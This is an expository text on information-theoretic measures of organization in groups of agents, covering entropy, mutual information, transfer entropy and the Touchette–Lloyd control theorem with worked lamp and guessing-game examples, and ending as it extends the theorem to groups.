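# Information-theoretic measures of organization in groups of agents

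## The question and the basic quantities

Information-theoretic measures of organization are statistics that an observer computes from a record of what the members of a group did. They are used to distinguish a group whose members happen to act at the same time from one whose members form an organized whole. The members, or agents, can be anything that acts in response to its surroundings, such as ants, traders, robots, or copies of a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Organization here means only statistical dependence among the parts of a group, and each measure has its own precise definition of it.

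A group's appearance is often a poor guide to whether it is organized. People in a square who all open their umbrellas at once look coordinated, though each of them is only responding to the rain. A crew that has divided up a job well can look chaotic, because everyone is doing something different. This has become a practical problem for software built from many LLM agents. Riedl (2025) opens *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* by asking when such a system is only a collection of agents and when it is an integrated collective.

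### Reading intentions and measuring dependence

One way to answer the question is to interpret the agents' words and behaviour as one would a person's. For example, if the transcript contains an offer to split the work and a cheerful reply, the observer concludes that the agents share a plan. This is called anthropomorphic inference, which means concluding that a system has human-like beliefs, intentions or feelings because it behaves like a person.

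People draw such conclusions on very little evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recalls Heider and Simmel's animation, in which viewers saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape in the movements of triangles and circles, and ELIZA, an early chatbot whose users read understanding and empathy into superficial cues. Language strengthens this tendency. For most of history only humans produced open-ended, meaningful language, so *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people use fluent, responsive speech as a sign of a mind. Specialists are also susceptible. For example, *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) describes language agents in terms of "human-like planning" and their communities in terms of "collective cognition".

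Freire and colleagues argue that human-like performance does not by itself establish a human-like mind, though they do not claim that every such attribution is wrong. Groups raise a further problem because language models learn from human text, which is full of people agreeing to cooperate. A model can therefore produce the phrases of teamwork whether or not its actions fit with those of other agents. The transcript would look much the same in both cases, so an observer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

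The other way is to ignore the content of the words and test whether knowing what one agent does helps to predict what another does. This needs only a record of states and actions. The calculation is the same for ants and chatbots, gives zero when the agents are independent, and can count as evidence against the claim that the group is organized. Varley (2023), in *Information Theory for Complex Systems Scientists*, adds that information theory detects non-linear dependence, which common statistical models miss.

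Information theory has excluded content from the start. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the engineer Claude Shannon set out to reproduce at one point a message selected at another, and he called the meaning of the message "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The problem depended on which of the possible messages the sender had picked. Varley reads the theory more broadly, as the mathematics of inference under uncertainty. On that reading, the unknown can be an agent's next move as well as a message.

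A positive result from this approach supports only limited conclusions. Riedl measures synergy, information about a target that is available only from several sources taken together, and calls it "a structural property of part-whole relationships". He warns against treating it as a sign of sophisticated cognition or consciousness, and notes that comparable structure arises among simple reinforcement learners (programs that adjust their behaviour to rewards) and in models of contagion. Whether organization implies collective agency in some weaker sense is disputed, but one can measure organization without settling that question.

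### Entropy

Take a variable whose value the observer does not yet know, such as an agent's next action. Call it $X$, and write $p(x)$ for the probability that it takes the value $x$. An outcome of probability $p(x)$ carries a surprise of $\log_2 (1/p(x))$ bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 therefore carries 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and a certain outcome carries none. Entropy is the average surprise:

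$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the observer is about $X$. An agent that flips a fair coin to choose between 0 and 1 has an entropy of 1 bit. If it chooses 1 nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if it always chooses 1, the entropy is zero.

The logarithm follows from three requirements that Shannon set for the measure. It must change continuously with the probabilities, and it must grow with the number of options when they are equally likely. Splitting one choice into two successive choices must also leave the total the same, when each stage is weighted by the probability that it occurs. Shannon proved that only this formula meets all three, up to the choice of unit.

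Varley gives a second interpretation of entropy, as the average number of yes/no questions needed to find out a variable's value. A fair die has an entropy of about 2.58 bits. A loaded die that shows a two in two thirds of its rolls, and each other face in one fifteenth, has about 1.7 bits, because asking "is it a two?" is usually enough to identify the roll. For a single roll of the fair die, the best scheme of questions takes 2.67 questions on average, slightly more than the entropy. The average per roll approaches the entropy only when the questions cover long runs of rolls together.

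Entropy also depends on what the observer knows. Varley stresses that it is not a property of a thing the way mass is. Someone who knows a program's random seed can compute all its "random" choices in advance, so those choices have zero entropy for that person.

### Conditional entropy and mutual information

Suppose the observer now learns the value of another variable, $Y$. The uncertainty about $X$ that remains, averaged over the values of $Y$, is the conditional entropy:

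$$H(X \mid Y) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 p(x \mid y) = H(X,Y) - H(Y)$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability that $x$ and $y$ occur together, $p(x \mid y)$ is the probability of $x$ once $y$ is known, and $H(X,Y)$ is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about the pair.

On average, extra knowledge never increases uncertainty, though a particular observation can. Suppose a guard always stays at its post unless an alarm sounds. The alarm sounds in one round out of ten, and the guard then stays or leaves with equal probability. An observer who cannot hear the alarm has 0.29 bits of uncertainty about whether the guard will stay. For an observer who can hear it, the uncertainty averages 0.10 bits, but rises to 1 bit in rounds when the alarm sounds.

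Varley notes that students tend to read $H(X \mid Y)$ as the amount of information $Y$ provides about $X$. It is the opposite, the uncertainty left over. The information provided is the drop from one figure to the other (0.19 bits in the case of the guard), and its name is mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. The equivalent form $H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$ is often the easiest to compute.

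### Two agents with two choices

Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 in every round, choosing each option half the time. Each agent's choice then has an entropy of 1 bit.

If A and B choose independently, the four pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 each have probability 1/4. The joint entropy is 2 bits and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits, so seeing A's choice does not help an observer guess B's.

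If they always make the same choice, only 00 and 11 occur, each with probability 1/2. The joint entropy is 1 bit, and the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Seeing A's choice now removes all uncertainty about B's. Some variations show what the number does and does not respond to (all values in bits):

| Behaviour of the pair | H(A) | H(B) | H(A,B) | I(A;B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fair choices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
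| B always matches A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B always does the opposite of A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B matches A nine times in ten | 1 | 1 | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| Both always choose 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Perfect opposition gives as much mutual information as perfect agreement, because in both cases each agent's choice can be predicted from the other's. This is useful for studying groups that divide labour, where the members ought to differ. Agreement alone is not evidence of dependence as mutual information measures it. In the last row, two agents always choose 1 and so agree in every round, but their mutual information is zero because there was never any uncertainty about either choice.

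### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Mutual information is a special case of a more general comparison between probability distributions. Suppose that a variable really follows the distribution $P$, while the observer works with a different distribution, $Q$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average cost of that mistake:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

In *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), the physicist Thomas Schreiber described the divergence as the excess number of bits needed to encode data when the code is designed for the wrong distribution. Recording the loaded die with a code meant for a fair one wastes 0.89 bits per roll, while recording a fair die with the loaded die's code wastes 0.77. Because the divergence changes when $P$ and $Q$ are swapped, it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

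Let $P$ be the actual joint distribution of the two agents' choices, and let $Q$ be the joint distribution if each agent made its choices with the same frequencies but independently of the other. The divergence between them is the mutual information. In the matching pair, an observer who assumes independence uses 2 bits per round to record both choices when 1 would be enough, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The same comparison between the actual group and a hypothetical group of independent members also works for larger groups.

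### Conditioning on a third variable

Often the observer knows something else as well, such as a signal that both agents receive. Conditional mutual information is the dependence between $X$ and $Y$ that remains when a third variable, $Z$, is known:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y,Z) = \sum_{x,y,z} p(x,y,z)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y \mid z)}{p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z)}$$

Conditional mutual information measures how many bits $Y$ adds about $X$ when $Z$ is already known. It can be smaller or larger than the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$, and the example of the two agents can illustrate both cases.

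Suppose A and B match because both copy the same public coin flip. Their mutual information is 1 bit, but their conditional mutual information given the coin is 0, because A's choice adds nothing about B's for an observer who has seen the coin. Now suppose they choose independently and a referee announces whether their choices matched. Their mutual information is 0, but an observer who hears the announcement can work out B's choice from A's, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) gives the general rule that conditioning the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ on $Z$ removes information about $X$ that $Y$ and $Z$ both hold, and adds information that only the two together provide.

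### Direction, time and cause

Mutual information is symmetric, so $I(X;Y) = I(Y;X)$. It is 1 bit whether B copies A, A copies B, or both copy a public coin, so we cannot identify the cause of the dependence from mutual information alone.

A partial improvement is to compare different moments. Time-delayed mutual information relates a state now to a state $\tau$ steps later:

$$I(X_t;Y_{t+\tau}) = \sum p(x_t,y_{t+\tau})\,\log_2 \frac{p(x_t,y_{t+\tau})}{p(x_t)\,p(y_{t+\tau})}$$

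The two variables can belong to different agents, or they can be the same variable at two times. In the second case, the number measures how well the present state of an agent, or of a whole group, predicts its future.

Suppose agent A flips a fair coin every round, and agent B repeats A's choice from the round before. Their choices within a single round are independent, so the ordinary mutual information between them is 0. The mutual information between A's choice now and B's choice in the next round is 1 bit, while that between B's choice now and A's next choice is 0. Comparing choices across rounds therefore reveals a dependence that comparing them within a round misses, and it shows that A leads and B follows.

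That order still does not show that A influences B. Suppose A and B have no contact, and a server sends a stream of random digits to A and the same stream to B one round later. If each agent plays the digit it receives, every probability is the same as before, and so is the mutual information at every delay. To tell the two cases apart, the observer has to know how the system is wired or interfere with it, for example by forcing A's choice and watching whether B follows.

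Mutual information can mislead in the same way when agents share a rhythm. Two agents that alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 by their own internal rules have 1 bit of mutual information at every delay. Schreiber found this in a simulated chain of units, each receiving input from only one neighbour. At a certain coupling strength, the chain settled into a two-step cycle, and the mutual information was 1 bit although the units were neither producing nor exchanging information.

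His remedy was to condition on the receiver's own past, which in the simplest case gives $I(X_t;Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t)$, a quantity he named transfer entropy. For the alternating agents this is correctly zero, because B's last choice already determines its next one. For the server it is still 1 bit, and it falls to zero only if the observer has recorded the server's stream and conditions on that too. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) argues that conditioning on the receiver's past also adds information that exists only in the two pasts jointly, as with the referee's announcement, so transfer entropy does not measure only the bits sent from one agent to the other. Riedl uses time-delayed mutual information in his guessing-game experiment with language models, and claims no causal direction for his results beyond the order in time.

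## What the Touchette–Lloyd theorem proves

So far, computing mutual information has required a record of both variables. Sometimes an observer knows the state of a system before and after an agent acted on it, but not what the agent did. A theorem from control theory, the study of how to steer systems towards wanted states, can still give a lower limit on how much the agent's actions depended on the system.

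In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system can add at most one bit to the entropy reduction the controller could achieve without information. Their 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a second proof and defines more carefully what a controller can achieve without information. Much of what one can infer from the theorem depends on that definition.

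### Blind and sighted policies

Suppose a lamp is on or off with equal probability, and a caretaker with a button that flips it wants to leave it in a predictable state. If he cannot see the lamp, the button doesn't help, because the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whether he presses it or not. If he can see the lamp, he presses the button only when the lamp is on, so it always ends up off. He has used one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd use the same example in both papers, expressed as a logic gate called a controlled-NOT.

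The general setting has three variables. $X$ is the state of the system before the controller acts, $C$ is the controller's action, and $X'$ is the state of the system afterwards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance, so we write it as $p(c \mid x)$. The dynamics, $p(x' \mid x,c)$, describe how the system responds to each action in each state. Together they give

$$p(x,c,x') = p(x)\,p(c \mid x)\,p(x' \mid x,c)$$

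A policy is blind if its actions do not depend on the state, so that $p(c \mid x) = p(c)$ and $I(X;C) = 0$. Pressing the button every time is a blind policy, and so is tossing a coin to decide whether to press it. A policy is sighted if $I(X;C)$ is greater than zero. Control theorists call blind policies open-loop and sighted policies closed-loop.

The theorem measures a policy by how much it reduces the system's entropy, $\Delta H = H(X) - H(X')$, where $H(X')$ is the uncertainty of an observer who does not know what the controller did. Touchette and Lloyd stress that this distinguishes control from measurement. Someone who looks at the lamp reduces his own uncertainty, but the lamp is as unpredictable as before to everyone else. A controller has to act on the system to make it more predictable for everyone.

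### The statement

The theorem is the inequality

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

On the left is the entropy that a particular sighted policy removes. On the right, $I(X;C)$ is the mutual information between the initial state and that policy's actions, and $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$ is the blind maximum, the most entropy that any blind policy could remove:

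$$\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} = \max_{p(x),\,c}\,\big[H(X) - H(X' \mid c)\big]$$

This maximum is taken over every possible initial distribution as well as every action, so the distribution that gives a blind policy its best result may be quite different from the one the sighted policy faces. In their 2000 letter, Touchette and Lloyd mention only the greatest decrease that open-loop control can obtain, but in their 2004 paper they state explicitly that the initial distribution can vary.

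The maximum does not need to include random policies, because mixing actions never does better than the best single action. If the lamp is on four times in five, a caretaker who presses at random makes the lamp less predictable.

For the lamp, the blind maximum is zero. Leaving it alone and flipping it both keep its two states distinct, so neither can reduce entropy, whatever the initial odds. The caretaker can therefore remove no more entropy than the information he has. If he had a master switch that turned the lamp off regardless of its state, the blind maximum would be 1 bit, because that action merges two states into one, and he would not need to look.

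Touchette and Lloyd also work out what happens when the sensor is unreliable. If the caretaker misreads the lamp one time in ten, one round in ten ends with the lamp on, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. He has removed 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information between the lamp and his action. But if the lamp is on at the start of only one round in five, the same caretaker removes 0.25 bits while his actions carry 0.36 bits about the lamp. The 2004 paper defines the controller's efficiency as the gain over blind control divided by the information gathered, which is about 71% in this second case.

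### The proof

The second proof, from 2004, works by sorting the rounds according to what the controller did. Take only the rounds in which it chose one particular action $c$. In those rounds the initial state follows the distribution $p(x \mid c)$, which differs from $p(x)$ because a sighted controller chooses $c$ more often in some states than in others. The action, however, is the same in all of them. So these rounds are statistically identical to those of a blind controller that always chooses $c$, working on a system whose initial distribution is $p(x \mid c)$. The blind maximum covers every initial distribution, including this one. Therefore

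$$H(X \mid c) - H(X' \mid c) \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$$

This holds for every action the controller uses. Averaging over the actions, each weighted by how often it occurs, gives

$$H(X \mid C) - H(X' \mid C) \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$$

The left side uses the final uncertainty of someone who knows the action. An observer who does not know it is at least as uncertain on average, so $H(X') \ge H(X' \mid C)$. Replacing $H(X' \mid C)$ with $H(X')$ can only make the left side smaller:

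$$H(X \mid C) - H(X') \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$$

We now add $H(X) - H(X \mid C)$, which is $I(X;C)$ by definition, to both sides. The left side becomes $H(X) - H(X')$, the entropy that the policy removed, and the right side becomes $\Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$, which completes the proof.

The same steps, written as an equation, show how a policy can fall short of the bound:

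$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} = I(X;C) + \big[H(X \mid C) - H(X' \mid C)\big] - I(X';C)$$

A policy falls short of the bound if its actions remove less entropy than the blind maximum from the states in which it uses them, which makes the middle term small. It also falls short if the final state still depends on what the controller did, which makes $I(X';C)$ positive. The caretaker who sees perfectly avoids this loss because his lamp is off at the end whether he pressed or not, so nobody could work out his action from it.

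In the earlier proof, which is closer to physics, the system, the controller and their surroundings are in a closed box whose total entropy cannot change. If the controller starts out uncorrelated with the system, any entropy that leaves the system must appear elsewhere in the box. An initial correlation relaxes this constraint by exactly the number of bits in the correlation. Touchette and Lloyd compare such a controller to Maxwell's demon, the imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by speed and so seems to get work without doing any. Under their bound, each bit the demon learns lets it extract at most $k_B T \ln 2$ of additional heat, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, or about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature.

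### A guessing game with five bits

*Proof Explained*, an online exposition of the theorem, illustrates it with a game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string of her own. The computer outputs 00000 if the two strings match and the string it picked otherwise. The player knows this rule and wants to minimize the output's entropy.

A player who knows nothing about the computer's string should enter anything except 00000, so suppose she enters 11111. The output is then 00000 whenever the computer picked 00000 or 11111, which happens with probability 2/32. Each of the other 30 strings is still the output with probability 1/32. The entropy falls only slightly, from 5 bits to 4.94.

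Suppose instead that she sees the first few bits before she answers. She copies those and fills in the rest with ones. If she sees $k$ bits, where $k$ is at most four, there are $2^k$ possible strings that she might enter, and each of them is one that she erases when the computer picks it. The output is then 00000 with probability $p_0 = (2^k + 1)/32$, and its entropy is

$$H(X') = p_0 \log_2 \frac{1}{p_0} + \frac{31 - 2^k}{32} \times 5$$

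If she sees all five bits, she always matches and the output is always 00000.

| Bits seen | Probability of 00000 | Output entropy (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) | Information the theorem guarantees (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/32 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 5/32 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 9/32 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 17/32 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

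The last column uses the blind maximum, which is 1 bit, not the 0.06 bits in the first row. For any fixed guess other than 00000, the computer's rule merges only two strings, the guess and 00000. Each output therefore has at most two possible inputs, so entropy can fall by at most 1 bit. It falls by the full bit if the computer picks 00000 or 11111 with equal probability and the player always enters 11111. Subtracting this 1 bit from the entropy removed gives the guarantee.

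So an observer who sees the entropy fall from 5 bits to zero can conclude that the player's answers carried at least 4 bits about the computer's string. This bound is correct but a little low. The answers of the player in the table carried all 5 bits, though she could have managed with slightly less, because 00000 comes out as 00000 whatever she enters. If she matches every other string and answers 00000 with a random one of the others, her answers carry 4.80 bits and the output is still certain.

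The theorem limits the total entropy removed, which cannot exceed the blind maximum plus all the information. One extra bit of information can remove more than one extra bit of entropy, as the table shows: going from four bits seen to five removes another 2.83 bits.

When the player sees four bits, the guarantee of 1.17 bits is far below the true 4. *Proof Explained* gives two ways to raise it. One is to keep a record of the player's answers and replace $H(X')$ with $H(X' \mid C)$, which appears in the middle of the proof. This raises the guarantee to just over 3 bits, but an observer with that record could usually compute the mutual information directly. The other is to have the computer pick only strings that end in 1. The same player then matches every time, and the entropy falls from 4 bits to zero. This gives a guarantee of 3 bits, and the observer does not need to see any of her answers.

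### Why the baseline covers every initial distribution

The theorem would be false if it made the simpler comparison between the sighted player and the best blind player facing the same strings. A harsher version of the game in *Proof Explained* shows this. A correct guess again gives 00000, but after a wrong guess the computer outputs one of the other 31 strings at random.

Suppose the computer picks 11111 or 01111 with equal probability, so the initial entropy is 1 bit. A player who sees the first bit always matches and brings the entropy to zero. A blind player can do no better than guess one of the two strings. Half the time she is wrong and the output is random, so the final entropy is 3.48 bits, an increase of 2.48. One bit of information therefore lowers the final entropy by 3.48 bits. If the theorem used this blind player as its baseline, it would be false, because it would require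 the sighted player's entropy reduction of 1 bit to be no greater than −2.48 + 1.

In the harsher game, the most a blind player can remove, over all initial distributions, is zero bits. She reaches this maximum when the computer's string is certain, because she can then enter that string every time. By the theorem, the sighted player can remove at most 0 + 1 bits, and she removes exactly that many. The maximum is taken over all initial distributions because the proof treats $p(x \mid c)$ as an initial distribution for a blind policy. Seeing the first bit turns a hard problem into a collection of easy ones, so the baseline has to allow for how well a blind policy would do on those.

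The blind baseline can also be negative in physical systems. Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 trajectories of the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic motion when applied repeatedly, under a controller that nudged the system towards one of four target points. Near the most unstable target, small differences grow by a factor of about 1.73 at every step. A blind controller cannot prevent this, so the blind baseline is −0.79 bits, and a controller needs at least 0.79 bits of information per step to keep the system where it is. To hold the system within some interval, the controller must measure it to within an interval 1.73 times narrower. No run beat the limit, but the simulated controller came close to it for all four targets when its sensor rounded the readings. It did noticeably worse when the sensor had random noise.

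### Inferring information from performance

Turned around, the theorem becomes a test:

$$I(X;C) \ge \Delta H_{\text{closed}} - \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$$

If a policy removes more entropy than any blind policy could, it is sighted, and its mutual information with the system is at least as large as the excess. *Proof Explained* calls this a selection theorem, meaning a result that lets one infer something about an agent's internals from its good performance. The observer needs the distribution of the system's states before and after, and must know the dynamics well enough to calculate the most entropy a blind policy could remove. If the observer underestimates that maximum, they will attribute information to the policy that it does not have.

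Mutual information does not identify the cause of a dependence. A caretaker who never looks at the lamp still counts as sighted if the same timetable governs both the lamp and the caretaker's presses.

Failing the test does not show that a policy is blind. Some environments lose entropy whatever the player does. Suppose the computer in the guessing game always outputs 00000, regardless of what it picked or what the player enters. Entropy falls by 5 bits every time, but the blind maximum is also 5 bits, so the guarantee is zero. That is reasonable here, since the player achieved nothing. The guarantee is less helpful when the environment has an easy option that the player does not use. Suppose one special string forces the output to 00000, and the output also becomes 00000 whenever the player matches the computer. The blind maximum is again 5 bits. A player who reads the whole string and copies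 it has 5 bits of information and uses all of them, but an observer can infer none of it from her results.

Although high performance implies information, a policy can have information and still perform badly. Imagine a player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each, so 10011 for 01100. Her answer reveals the computer's string completely, so the mutual information is 5 bits. But she never matches, so the output is as random as the input, and she does worse than a blind player who always enters 11111. In the equation for the shortfall, $I(X;C)$ and $I(X';C)$ are both 5 bits and cancel. If the actions have no effect on the system, all policies score the same, however much information they have.

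### Goals other than low entropy

The theorem's most serious limitation is that entropy is often a poor measure of success, because it ignores which state the system ends up in. A heating controller that always lets the house freeze scores as well as one that always keeps it at 20 degrees. Some goals even require high entropy, as when a poker player mixes raises, calls and folds to stay unpredictable. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite to control, and their later paper mentions other possible criteria, including energy consumption and the divergence between the system's distribution and a target distribution.

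Giving each final state a value and replacing entropy with expected value would not repair the test, because the new test could never detect information. Suppose a player earns one point for opening a combination lock. If the initial distribution is free to vary, a blind player does best when the combination is certain to be 1234 and she enters 1234, which earns one point every time. No player can average more than one point, however much she knows, so knowledge can never raise her score above the blind maximum. The same problem arises in every game, because expected value for a fixed action is an average over initial states, and the blind maximum therefore always comes from the single best pairing of a state with an action. Entropy is not an average of this kind, which is why the original theorem avoids the problem.

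A better repair uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a system with $n$ possible states, entropy equals $\log_2 n$ minus the divergence of the system's distribution from the uniform one. Removing entropy therefore means moving the distribution away from uniform, and the original proof also works for moving away from any other fixed distribution. Moving towards a distribution is harder, and a generalisation from August 2026 covers this case.

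Let $G$ be a goal distribution over outcomes, and let $P_x$ be the distribution of outcomes that a policy produces when the initial state is $x$. The policy's loss, $L$, is the divergence $D(G \,\|\, P_x)$ averaged over the initial states. It is zero only if the policy produces the goal distribution in every initial state that can occur. Write $L_{\text{blind}}$ for the smallest loss that a blind policy can achieve. Then

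$$I(X;C) \ge L_{\text{blind}} - L - \kappa\sqrt{L}$$

The number $\kappa$ depends only on the initial distribution. With $n$ equally likely states, and all quantities in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), $\kappa = \sqrt{2} + \ln n/\sqrt{2}$ is large enough. Unlike the original theorem, this one compares the sighted policy with blind policies that face the same initial distribution, but it adds a correction term $\kappa\sqrt{L}$. This term weakens the bound for policies that miss the goal and disappears for those that reach it exactly.

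For example, suppose it rains on half of all days, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. Its goal is always to be outside, with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it is dry. An agent that does not know the weather can do no better than toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, and its loss is 1 bit. If another agent succeeds on 99% of rainy days and 99% of dry days, its loss is 0.014 bits and the correction is 0.28 bits, so its actions must carry at least 0.71 bits of information about the weather.

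The original theorem gives no guarantee in this case. The agent almost always succeeds. It reduces 1 bit of uncertainty about the weather to 0.08 bits about whether it is outside and suitably equipped, and so removes 0.92 bits. But a blind policy of always staying at home removes the full bit, because the agent is then never outside and the outcome is certain.

The inequality can be false without the correction term. If the agent's failures consist of taking the umbrella on dry days and forgetting it on wet ones, its actions carry 0.92 bits of information about the weather, but the uncorrected inequality would require at least 0.99 bits.

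The gap between the two bounds can also be wide when a policy never fails. Suppose a web service has six equally likely faults and five possible repairs. Four of the repairs fix one fault each, and the fifth fixes the remaining two. An engineer always chooses the right repair, so the loss is zero and there is no correction. The best blind policy chooses the fifth repair a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, and its loss is 2.25 bits. The engineer's choices must therefore carry at least 2.25 bits about the fault, and they carry exactly that amount.

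By the original theorem, the engineer has reduced 2.58 bits of uncertainty about the fault to none about whether the service works. The blind maximum is 2.32 bits, reached by always applying a repair that fixes one fault when the actual fault is equally likely to be any of the other five, so that the service always stays broken. The theorem therefore guarantees only the difference, 0.26 bits. The blind maximum is so high because predictable failure also has low entropy, and the maximum is taken over all initial distributions, including the one that makes failure most predictable.

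The newer baseline is also easier to compute. Finding the original blind maximum can require searching over every initial distribution, whereas $L_{\text{blind}}$ involves only one. The Richardson–Lucy algorithm, a standard iterative method, finds $L_{\text{blind}}$ as long as each outcome in the goal distribution can occur under at least one action.

### Is mutual information a model of the world?

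An agent can pass either test without having a model of its environment. For example, a light sensor can be wired to press the caretaker's button whenever the lamp is on. This device has 1 bit of mutual information with the lamp and controls it perfectly, but nothing inside it represents what the button does, because the builder already knew that and wired the device accordingly.

Controlling a system well requires actions that fit both the system's current state and the way it responds. $I(X;C)$ concerns only the current state. The player who always entered the opposite string had complete information about the state, but her policy was wrong for the rules of the game. *Proof Explained* leaves open whether a similar theorem could detect that a policy models the dynamics.

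Other results do connect performance with the dynamics. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, consider an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions in which the next state depends, partly by chance, on the current state and action. An observer who initially treats all possible dynamics as equally likely learns exactly $n \log m$ bits about the environment from seeing a deterministic policy that is optimal for some non-constant reward. With ten states and four actions, this is 20 bits. There are $m^n$ deterministic policies, so no single one could convey more. An outsider can extract this information from the policy, given that it is optimal, but it does not follow that the agent stores or uses a description of the dynamics.

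Richens, Everitt and Abel prove in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from its policy. Better performance, or more complex goals, require a more accurate model. This is closer to the everyday meaning of "world model" and a much stronger conclusion than a minimum number of bits, but it also requires a much stronger assumption, that the agent is competent across a range of goals. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem needs only one step of one task, a condition that the lamp's sensor meets.

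## Applying the theorem to a group of agents

The Touchette–Lloyd theorem concerns one controller and one system. To apply it to a group, we can treat everything the members do in a round as one joint action. If the group has $n$ members and $C_i$ is the action of member $i$, the test becomes

$$I(X;C_1,\dots,C_n) \ge \Delta H_{\text{group}} - \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{group}}$ is the entropy that the group removes. Touchette and Lloyd did not consider groups. The extension to groups, with the lamp examples below, is a fresh derivation from their theorem and not a published result.

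### Which premises still hold

The proof does not depend on what an action consists of, so the theorem also applies to joint actions. However, the blind maximum now covers every fixed joint action, including any plan the members agreed in advance. Suppose a machine resets to a known state only if four people pull four levers at the same moment. A crew that has rehearsed this can do it with their eyes closed, so the theorem guarantees zero bits. It cannot detect organization that consists of carrying out a fixed plan. Mutual information between the members cannot detect it either, as with the two agents that always chose 1.

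A group is blind only if its joint action is independent of the state, so checking each member separately is not enough. Suppose a lamp is on or off with equal probability, and one caretaker presses its toggle button or leaves it alone at random. A second caretaker then looks at the lamp and presses the button if it is on. The lamp always ends up off, so the two remove 1 bit. Each caretaker's action is independent of the lamp's initial state, but the two actions together determine it.

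The theorem covers a single step, but groups usually act over many, and it can fail if something random happens during that time. Suppose a power surge resets the lamp to on or off at random halfway through the night, and a caretaker looks only after the surge and turns the lamp off if it is on. He removes 1 bit and the blind maximum is zero, yet his action carries no information about the lamp's initial state. The theorem holds again if the observer counts the outcome of the surge as part of the initial state.

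*Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the published multi-step version of the bound "very weak". That version only establishes that some strategy obeys a bound that sums the information from each step. Other strategies can violate this bound, because the sum omits correlations between the current action and earlier measurements. Touchette and Lloyd suggest conditioning every quantity on the record of past actions, which allows for controllers with memory. To apply this to a group, the observer would need a record of every member's past actions.

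Touchette and Lloyd also merge the sensor and the actuator into one device to simplify their analysis. In a group, the member who sees the problem may not be the one who can fix it, in which case information has to travel between them.

### Groups of caretakers

Suppose there are several lamps, each with a button that flips it. If we write 1 for on or pressed and 0 for off or not pressed, the final state is $X' = X \oplus C$, where $X$ is the initial state of the lamps, $C$ is the group's actions, and $\oplus$ is XOR, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. As with a single lamp, the blind maximum is zero, so the group's actions must carry at least as many bits of information about the lamps as the number of bits of entropy the group removes.

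Two lamps are each on or off with equal probability, independently of each other. Each of two caretakers sees and controls a different lamp, and presses its switch if it is on. Both lamps end up off, so the group has removed 2 bits of entropy, and its joint action carries 2 bits of information about the lamps' initial states. But the mutual information between the caretakers' actions is zero, and they need no contact with each other. A thousand such caretakers, each with their own lamp, would remove 1,000 bits without being organized as a group.

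Suppose a corridor has ten lamps on one circuit, and a coin toss decides whether they all start on or all start off. Ten caretakers each watch and control one lamp. Either all ten press their switches or none do, so any two caretakers have 1 bit of mutual information, the maximum for two yes/no choices, even though they have not interacted. The theorem correctly guarantees 1 bit of information between the group and the lamps, but the statistics would be identical if one caretaker looked and shouted to the other nine. Conditioning on the state of the lamps does not distinguish the two cases either, because it reduces the mutual information between the caretakers to zero in both. Copies of a language model that receive the same prompt can also correlate without interacting.

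The theorem is more useful when the group's members have different abilities. Suppose a lookout can see a single lamp but has no button, and an operator has the button but cannot see the lamp. If the lamp ends up off every time, the operator's presses must carry 1 bit of information about the lamp, which he could only have got from the lookout.

The data-processing inequality makes this argument precise. If $X$ affects $A$ only through $M$, then

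$$I(X;A) \le I(M;A) \quad\text{and}\quad I(X;A) \le I(X;M)$$

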